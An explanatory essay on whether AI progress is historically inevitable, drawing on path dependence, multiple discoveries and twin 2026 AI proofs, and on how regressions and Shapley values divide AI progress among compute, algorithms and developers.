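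Drago also objects that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. If people don't develop a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it didn't offer a decisive advantage, and if people develop it later, they can say that it was inevitable. This is a fair complaint about the essay, but measuring the advantage in advance and setting a deadline would make the thesis falsifiable. For instance, someone might predict that any method that halves the cost of training will be in use at five leading labs within a year.

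Drago thinks AI's own history depended on choices. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people inside the company didn't expect it to succeed. He concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer, and points out that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But this shows only that progress surprised the experts. To find out how much ChatGPT's release mattered, we would have to estimate when another company would have released a popular chatbot, and he doesn't try to.

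He is less convincing when he says that Mechanize contradicts itself by recruiting people to bring about something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can speed up or delay automation, and someone who thinks people can change only its timing can still sensibly try to do so.

Rare events are a more serious problem for structural explanations. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and the computer industry might have taken generations to recover. The outcome is therefore stable only across histories that avoid such disasters, and nobody knows what share of histories do.

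### Path dependence

An outcome is *path-dependent* if it depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Paul David, the critic of Fogel's railroad estimate, gave the standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The designers of an early typewriter arranged its letters partly to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned that layout, offices bought the machines that typists knew, and manufacturers made what offices bought. So the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout, and the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

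*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found serious flaws in the Navy experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists. QWERTY is still a good example of a standard that persisted because people had already adopted it, but the evidence that it was inferior is weak.

The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the process. Two technologies, A and B, each become more valuable as more people use them. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and half of them naturally prefer each technology. Suppose a user gets 10 points from the preferred technology or 7 from the other, plus 2 points for every earlier user of whichever they choose. One run might go like this:

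| User | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Total users of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 + 2 = 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 2 = 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 10 + 4 = 14 | 7 + 2 = 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | B | 7 + 6 = 13 | 10 + 2 = 12 | A | 4 and 1 |

The fifth user chooses A despite preferring B, and everyone afterwards will also choose A. If the third and fourth users had preferred B, B would have taken the whole market. With these numbers, a technology wins as soon as it leads by two users, and the chance that neither has won after ten arrivals is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

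Someone who knew all the numbers could confidently predict that one technology would take over, and that prediction is structural. They could only guess which technology would win, because that depends on who happened to arrive early.

AI research may work in a similar way. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Neural networks need vast numbers of simple calculations done in parallel, which the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did badly. Their use grew quickly after researchers adopted graphics chips, which companies had developed largely for video games. Chip designers now build for neural networks, which makes it harder for a very different method to compete. Highly capable AI could therefore be nearly inevitable even if its present form is an accident.

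### Counting independent discoveries

We can't rerun history with different people, but sometimes several people make the same discovery independently. Sociologists call these cases *multiples*. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus and the theory of natural selection, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports on 264 that he studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the rest had between five and nine.

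Merton thought that multiples were the normal pattern and that discoveries with a single discoverer needed special explanation. He argued that many of those would have been multiples if other researchers working on the same problem hadn't stopped when they saw the answer in print. Barnett and colleagues quote him in support of their view.

Merton's figures also fit a model in which discovery is random. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But only one man reaches for each of 368 apples, and nobody reaches for another 368. In this model, most discoveries have a single discoverer, and more than a third of the possible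 discoveries are never made. The good fit doesn't prove that discovery is random, but it does show that a list of multiples can't establish that discoveries are inevitable, because the list leaves out everything that nobody found.

The inventions in such lists are also unusual. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) reviewed the histories of celebrated inventions and concluded that several teams had reached nearly all of them at about the same time. Accidental discoveries were the main exception. But inventions become celebrated partly because many people wanted them, and that demand tends to attract many inventors. An obscure training technique may have had only one team close to inventing it.

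Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), in *Scooped!*, studied biologists who lost a race to work out the shape of a protein. Biologists deposit their results in a public database, usually before they publish, so the database includes teams that a rival then beat. The losing teams were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish than the winners. In this field, another team would usually have made the discovery without the winner. However, the study covers only projects that had a rival, and proteins are unusually well-defined targets.

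Dates are more informative than counts. In about a fifth of Merton's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were a decade or more apart. Secret research provides some of the best examples, because the later discoverer can't have learned from the earlier one. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method for encrypting messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977. Without Cocks's work, researchers outside GCHQ took four more years to find it.

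### The twin refutations of October 2026

The closest thing to a textbook case of multiple discovery in recent AI research concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of computers. It deals with a puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to set n on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, which had stood since 1999, was that even the best possible method takes exponential time, with an exponent that grows in proportion to n.

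Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and that the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Hours later, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic announced that its own model had produced a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's originators, was shocked that both models had found the proof on the same day.

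If OpenAI had never attempted the problem, Anthropic's model would apparently still have solved it that day. Neither company's staff, management or private methods were necessary. This is strong evidence for a structural explanation, at least on this question.

The pair of discoveries shows much less about what the two companies had in common, because a multiple is evidence only about the things its discoverers did not share. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists 92 references to earlier work, and OpenAI's model could draw on the same literature. Both companies train large language models in broadly similar ways, on chips from a few manufacturers. Without that literature or those chips, there might have been no refutation.

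Shared inputs make double discoveries more common, but they also make a second lab a less reliable backup. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some general advance in AI arrives this year. If it does, each of two labs has an 80 per cent chance of solving a certain problem, and if it doesn't, neither can. Each lab's overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. The chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 per cent, twice what it would be if the labs were independent. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 48 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for independent labs.

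The matching dates need an explanation too. They could easily be luck, since two labs that were each equally likely to find the proof on any day in October, independently of each other, would have found it on the same day about one time in 31. Or both labs may have just acquired models that were strong enough and tried them on the same famous problems. The hypothesis was an obvious target because hundreds of studies relied on it, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) notes that Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it in public.

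News may also have passed between the labs. There is no evidence of that for this proof, but it happened with another proof a few weeks earlier. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The company began work on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It used about 10,000 AI agents, which cost millions of dollars.

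The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been making progress on the same problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. OpenAI's model used an approach that originated with two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Even if no details leaked, a rival can learn from a rumour of success that a problem is worth millions of dollars of compute this month. Anyone who counted these as two independent efforts would therefore expect OpenAI to have acted sooner on its own than it would have.

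We could largely determine how independent the October proofs were with records of when each lab chose its problem, what prompts its staff gave the model and how much compute it used. GeekWeek reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed its prompts or its compute.

### Societies that developed apart

Peoples who had no contact for thousands of years are closer to being truly independent cases. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 met a society that had separately developed irrigated farming, planned cities, professional armies and tax collectors.

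Such lists contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Spain got most of these things from elsewhere, including its crops from the Near East and its zero from India by way of Arab scholars. The comparison is therefore between the Old World and the New, which gives us two histories. Similar developments also happened at very different times in each. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia in about 3300 BC and in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later.

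In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) compared separated regions to test one structural variable, population. He theorized that more people produce more ideas, so larger regions, which could support more people, should have advanced faster. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By about 1500, the regions ranked as he predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's technology was simpler still, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

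Kremer's comparison of five regions can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in climate or in the animals available for farming. But it is a better test than a list of similarities, because it specifies the structural variable and predicts what happens when that variable changes. It also suggests that some societies can take thousands of years longer than others to reach a common destination, if there is one.

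No comparison of this kind exists for AI, because Chinese and American developers read each other's papers and can train models on each other's outputs. When they converge on a design, it may be the only good one, or one developer may have copied the other.

### When leading scientists die

Another test is to see what happens to a field after an important person in it dies unexpectedly. Such a death comes close to an intervention, because it usually has nothing to do with how promising the field was.

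In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover, so these stars were evidently hard for their colleagues to replace.

A whole field has more ways to adjust. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas of 452 star scientists who died early with similar areas whose stars lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the area. Other scientists published about 8 per cent more, and within roughly five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Many of them came from outside the area, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

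Whether the leading figure made a difference depends on the outcome being explained. The amount of good research in the area held up after the loss, but the area pursued different ideas because the newcomers built on different earlier work. The leading figure had apparently been keeping outsiders away, perhaps without meaning to.

These results probably apply only partly to AI. Most of the stars had already made their main discoveries and trained their students, so we can't tell from their deaths what would have happened if they had never entered the field. Newcomers to an area of biology could also apply for the grants that the star no longer held, while a newcomer to frontier AI would need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

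### What a stable outcome leaves open

An outcome can look inevitable because we have described it loosely. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, so described that broadly, the turbine was independently invented more than once. But de Laval's ran at very high speed and suited small machines such as cream separators, while Parsons' more important design could drive power stations and ships. Without Parsons, the world would still have had a steam turbine in 1890, but not that design.

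The same problem affects the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same AI whatever we do. Two models might pass the same exams while one is much easier to use for crime. One might be available only through a company that can withdraw it, while anyone can download the other. Before using the claim to dismiss a decision as unimportant, we have to check that "roughly the same" covers the properties the decision would have changed.

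How an outcome comes about can matter as much as the outcome itself. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize from a self-described technological determinist, compares countries that left the British Empire. Britain was too small to rule so much of the world for ever, so these countries would have become independent in any case. But Canada gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

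Timing is easy to lose sight of when the evidence covers centuries. Printers in China were using movable type about four hundred years before Gutenberg. This looks like two societies finding the same technology to someone studying the last two thousand years, but the delay meant that a European born in 1100 never had printed books.

AI policy usually concerns much shorter periods. Suppose that a dangerous capability arrives before 2050 in every plausible version of history, and that adequate defences against it will be ready in 2030. A decision that delays the capability from 2029 to 2031 doesn't affect the structural claim that it arrives before 2050, but it means the defences are ready in time.

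## Dividing past progress between compute, algorithms and developers

Many claims about what drives AI are about shares, such as that compute accounts for four-fifths of recent progress or that companies' private methods account for a sixth. These figures usually come from a statistical analysis of many past models. Before relying on one, we need to know what it is a share of and how the analysts divided the total.

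### The standard method

Analysts list a large number of models and record each one's test score, training compute, release date and developer. They then run a regression, which finds the version of a formula that best fits the data. A simple formula would be

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × years + d + e

Here b is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds, which is the scaling law. "Years" counts from the start of the data, and g is the number of points models gain each year with compute unchanged, which analysts treat as algorithmic progress. Each developer has its own d, which is how far its models score above or below those of a reference group with the same compute and date. The constant a sets the starting level, and e is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

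Suppose b is 20 and g is 10. A year of algorithmic progress then adds as many points as multiplying compute by

10^(10/20) = 3.2

which is the compute-equivalent gain. A developer whose d is 20 matches the reference group with a tenth of the compute.

This calculation divides by b, so the gain is very sensitive to b. If b were 10 instead of 20, the same ten points a year would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year. The g term also includes anything other than compute that improved over the period, so the method doesn't measure algorithms directly.

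### Why the credit is hard to divide

In the formula above, the contributions simply add up. They stop doing so when compute and algorithms make each other more useful. Take a test on which models get these invented scores:

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 10 | 15 |
| New compute | 30 | 60 |

The total gain is 50 points. If we apply the but-for test and remove the new compute, the score falls from 60 to 15, a loss of 45. If we remove the new algorithms instead, it falls to 30, a loss of 30. These losses add up to 75, which is more than the total gain. Adding each input separately to the starting point doesn't account for the total either. New compute alone adds 20 points and new algorithms alone add 5, while the other 25 appear only when a developer has both.

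The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over the two possible orders. If compute comes first, it adds 20 points and algorithms then add 30. If algorithms come first, they add 5 and compute then adds 45. The averages are

compute: (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5  
algorithms: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5

These do add up to 50. With two inputs, the method gives each input what it adds alone plus half of the 25 points that need both. Splitting those points equally is only a convention, though a reasonable one.

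By the Shapley value, compute accounts for 65 per cent of the gain. A developer with the new algorithms but not the new compute would have lost 45 points, or 90 per cent of the gain. A developer with the old algorithms would gain 20 points, or 40 per cent, from the new compute. The 65 per cent figure is the average of these two effects and does not match either one. To predict the effect of a chip restriction, we need to know which box of the table the developer is in and whether it would respond by finding other algorithms.

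### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this approach on 124 models that identify the objects in photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Leaving out the error term, their formula is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)  
C = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(compute)  
D = β₁ + β₂ × (year − 2012) + β₃ × log(data)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and data is the number of training images. The numbers α₃ and β₃ measure how much it helps to add compute and images, respectively, while α₂ and β₂ measure how much algorithms improve each year at using them. The constants α₁ and β₁ set the starting levels. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a model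 short of data will do badly however much compute it has.

With three inputs (compute, data and algorithms), there are six orders to average over. The resulting shares depend heavily on which two models are compared. Between AlexNet, the model that made neural networks popular in 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, algorithms account for 71 per cent of the progress and compute for 29 per cent. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a still later model, algorithms account for 25 per cent, compute for 50 per cent and data for 25 per cent. Across all the pairs, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and compute had been about equally important.

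Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier estimated 16 months by measuring how much compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet. The result of that approach depends on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 per cent but under one month for 88 per cent, because the early methods would have needed an implausibly large amount of compute to reach 88 per cent. Someone could therefore make algorithms look more important by choosing a harder target.

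### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for models that predict text. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Their formula is for the *loss*, L, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better:

L = (A / Nᵅ) × e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B / Dᵝ) × e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

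N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. The first term is the error from too small a model, and the second is the error from too little text. A and B set the size of these errors, while α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. r and s measure how fast the errors shrink over time when N and D stay the same.

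We can get the halving time from the published estimates. With α = 0.068 and r = 0.004, the model size needed for a given error halves every (0.068 / 0.004) × ln 2 = 11.8 years. With β = 0.040 and s = 0.036, the text needed halves every 0.77 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply and their rates add:

1 / (1/11.8 + 1/0.77) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate on many random resamples of the data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Neither r nor s is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because resamples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that something other than scale improved, but poor evidence of whether models got better at using their size or at using text.

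Their Shapley values, with the two kinds of scaling and the two kinds of efficiency added together, include these:

| From | To | Bigger models and more text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

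Across all the pairs they compared, they credited scaling with 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms with the rest. Algorithms had the smaller share because spending on compute had grown faster, not because algorithmic progress had slowed.

The same paper contains a second division. Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold, and better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 6 / 10.3, or 58 per cent, of the combined increase. This differs from the earlier 81 per cent partly because the dates are different, and partly because 58 per cent is a share of the growth in effective compute, while 81 per cent is a share of the fall in prediction error.

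A small share for algorithms also doesn't mean that developers could have done without them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They add that this may be too low, because the transformer also made it easier to use huge amounts of compute. That benefit is like the 25 points in the invented example, which appear only when a developer has both inputs.

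### What counts as an algorithm

Analysts count whatever progress compute doesn't explain as algorithmic, so what the algorithmic share includes varies from study to study. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) examines how much time language models save professionals on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56 per cent of the improvement to training compute and the other 44 per cent to "algorithmic progress", which in this study includes people getting better at using the models.

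Better data is the largest disputed item. Ho and colleagues could not separate it from better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) says he thinks better data explains most of the total. He points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which label data largely for AI developers, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

One way to check is to hold the data fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, always on the same text. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, which rises to about 2.2-fold after allowing for better data and better decisions about how much of it to use. Gundlach suspects that much of the extra gain came from how developers used their data, for example by no longer training on the same text ten times, and less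 from the quality of the text. But he finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

Another check is to hold the whole recipe fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then took three families of models from Meta, each of which used a single recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability rose with compute inside each family. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. The best models were gaining another 0.297 units a year that compute didn't explain, so the yearly gain was

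e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The slope is the weak point of the estimate because it differs between model families. The LLaMA 2 slope implies a gain of about fourfold a year, while the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope implies about twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of both papers, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Unlike Gundlach's figure, his guess covers work done after the main training run. Over five years, a gain of 1.6-fold a year multiplies to about 10, and tenfold a year to 100,000. The two rates therefore give very different estimates of how long a country could keep up with a fixed stock of chips. Such a country might also miss out on the scale-dependent part of the gain, which researchers detect by removing one technique at a time.

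### Adding the developers

The 2024 study of language models assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, drops that assumption. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their regression is

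ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute, calculated as 6 × the number of weights × the amount of training text. The term δ is the progress shared by the whole field, with one value for each of three periods. The term ν is the developer's advantage, with separate values for ten major developers and for groups of large, medium and small ones. The term ε is the remainder specific to the individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

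The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent, 1 for 73 per cent and 2 for 88 per cent. Using log-odds prevents the formula from predicting scores above 100 per cent. The estimate of β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent.

For shared progress, models in the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than equally large models in the first. Converting this to compute gives

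10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 7.5

A developer in late 2024 therefore needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than the same developer would have needed in early 2023. That is a three- to fourfold gain per year, consistent with most of the earlier estimates. The gain wasn't steady, however, because in the regression all of it came between the first and second of the three periods.

The differences between developers are larger. Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The gaps among the leading companies are smaller. Between Nvidia and DeepSeek, for example, the gap is about 27-fold. For OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the advantage over small developers is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

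Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency, so the developer is evidently a poor guide to how efficient its next model will be. Among the ten major developers, after adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 1/41 as much compute as one at the 10th percentile to get the same score. Some of these models may specialise in tasks the score doesn't measure, and some experiments presumably went badly.

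### Shares of the differences between models

Mertens and colleagues report several kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. One is the share of the variation in scores that each factor explains. They calculated these shares using Shapley values because the factors overlap. For example, one developer may make mostly large models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, developers 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent is specific to individual models.

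The developers' share is 14–18 per cent in the paper's summary but 14–34 per cent in its results section. The 14 per cent figure is for all 809 models. For the 122 models from major developers, the share is about 16 per cent. The higher figures, up to 34 per cent, come from splitting those 122 models in half by size and analysing each half separately. The paper doesn't specify which samples the 14–18 per cent range covers, but the range fits the samples that include models of all sizes.

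Splitting the models by size raises the developers' share because models in the same half have more similar amounts of compute. If every model had the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation in scores, however much it affected them. A share of variation describes how the models in a particular group differed, so we can't use it to work out how much cutting a developer's compute would change a score.

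### Shares of performance at the frontier

The paper's best-known estimate is that compute accounts for 80–90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score, in log-odds, among the terms of the regression. Compute's share was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's whole score. The middle column below shows the improvement from one model to the other, as changes in log-odds. The right-hand column compares the first model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent with the smallest one to do so.

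| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30 to 85 per cent while compute grew about 5,000-fold. Compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its size, date and developer would predict. Below the frontier, Minitron slightly outscored Flan-UL2 with 50 times less compute. Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to that. If small developers are included, the compute needed for a score of 15 per cent fell nearly 8,000-fold.

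The frontier result depends on a few numbers that could easily be wrong. One is the compute behind GPT-4.5, for which Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. They reran the analysis without the 16 models whose compute was estimated this way. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute contributed 1.5, still more than any other factor.

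The slope matters even more. For the larger half of the major developers' models, which are most like the frontier, the estimate of β is 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two-thirds, and shared progress would account for a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. This half contains only 61 models, so its estimates aren't necessarily better, but they suggest that "mostly compute" is a safer conclusion than "80–90 per cent".

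The regression also assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, which excludes the kind of interaction in the invented example. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the slope change over time. The slope got steeper, as it would if newer methods worked better at larger scale, but not by enough to rule out chance.

On a second test, which used difficult mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was 75 per cent for the first model and 73 per cent for the last. Shared progress contributed a factor of 11, and the spread between models from the same developer grew to a factor of 186. Skill at mathematics seems to depend more on what a developer chooses to train for.

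### What the developers' share includes

A high ν could come from clever engineering, but also from better data or distillation. Nvidia made Minitron, for example, by cutting down a larger model and then training the remainder to imitate the original. The formula for compute counts only the small model's weights and training text, so it leaves out the compute used for the larger model and makes Nvidia look more efficient than it was. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs would get the same undeserved credit.

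The formula also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before a final training run, even though these use most of a developer's research compute. If a company finds an efficient recipe by running thousands of experiments, the recipe's efficiency counts as the company's skill in the regression, although a company with fewer chips might never have found it. The developers' share may therefore include some of the effect of compute.

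In another respect, the share is too small, because when one developer invents a technique and others copy it, the gain moves from ν to δ and counts as shared progress. Epoch AI describes how quickly this can happen. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other labs followed with their own. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. A developer whose every idea spread immediately would have no measured advantage, even if the field would have been years behind without that developer.

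The data include few reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With the ten added back, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they include none of today's leading models.

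## When the variables depend on one another

A regression that divides past progress among compute, algorithms and developers treats each as if it could have changed while the others stayed the same. In practice they change together. The largest training runs are also the most recent, labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, some methods help mainly at large scale, and the experiments that lead to new methods require compute. These problems cause different errors and need different remedies.

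### Compute and the calendar

Take the simple formula for a model's score again, without the terms for the developer and the individual model:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × years

Suppose also that every lab multiplied its compute by ten each year, and that scores rose by 30 points a year. Compute and time then always rise together, so the data reveal only that b + g = 30. Very different accounts fit equally well:

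| Points per tenfold rise in compute (b) | Points per year from better algorithms (g) | Compute-equivalent gain per year | Points per year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.6-fold | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.2-fold | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 100-fold | 20 |

All of these rows predict another 30 points if compute keeps growing tenfold a year, so anyone who expects that growth can use any of them. Their predictions differ only if the growth stops, and someone considering a chip restriction needs to know what happens then.

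Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*. In real data, compute and time aren't perfectly correlated, so the coefficients can be estimated, but imprecisely. If r is the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the date, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. That factor is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7.1 when r is 0.99.

When variables depend on one another, a formula usually fits the data well as a whole but leaves the effects of individual variables very uncertain. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms and larger scale arrived together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. When they left out the transformers, about half of their data, the estimated time for the required compute to halve changed only from 8.4 months to 8.8. But the 95 per cent interval then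 ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Negative values would mean that algorithms had got worse, and the remaining data couldn't rule that out. They also tried about 90 versions of their formula. Pooling the ten best gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, compared with 4.5 to 14.3 for their preferred version.

Another symptom of collinearity is that one coefficient goes up when the other goes down. In the regression from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the slope for compute is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. Shared progress is worth a 1.7-fold rise in compute for the smaller half and about a 50-fold rise for the larger half. Collinearity would produce this pattern, although compute may also really do less for large models than for small ones.

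Adding models that follow the same trend helps only slowly. Models that break the trend, such as small models trained with recent methods, are much more useful. In their 2025 study of 38 tests, Ho and colleagues compared models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of the same level. Capability at a given level of compute typically rose by about 0.4 units a year, somewhat more than the 0.297 they had estimated by subtracting the effect of compute. Matching models by compute largely removes its influence, but leaves few models to compare.

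An analyst can also take b from an experiment that trains one recipe at several sizes. In the invented example, if b is 20, then g is 10. But any error in b carries over to g. If b is really 25, we have estimated the contribution of algorithms at twice its true value.

### Labs choose how much compute to use

A lab usually tries a method in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for. If good results lead it to choose a larger run, an analyst who can't observe the method's quality will attribute too much of the run's high score to compute. This problem is called *endogeneity*, and it arises when an input is chosen in response to something unmeasured that also affects the outcome.

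Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, applied this argument to the 2024 study of language models. He replaced that study's assumption of equally good labs with a term, ε, for how far a lab's methods were ahead of or behind the trend. To keep the algebra simple, he considered only the amount of training text, D:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(D) − s × years − β × ε

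Here β measures how much extra text helps and s measures how fast the loss falls when the amount of text stays the same, so the rate of algorithmic progress is s/β. An analyst who can't observe ε has to fit the formula without its last term.

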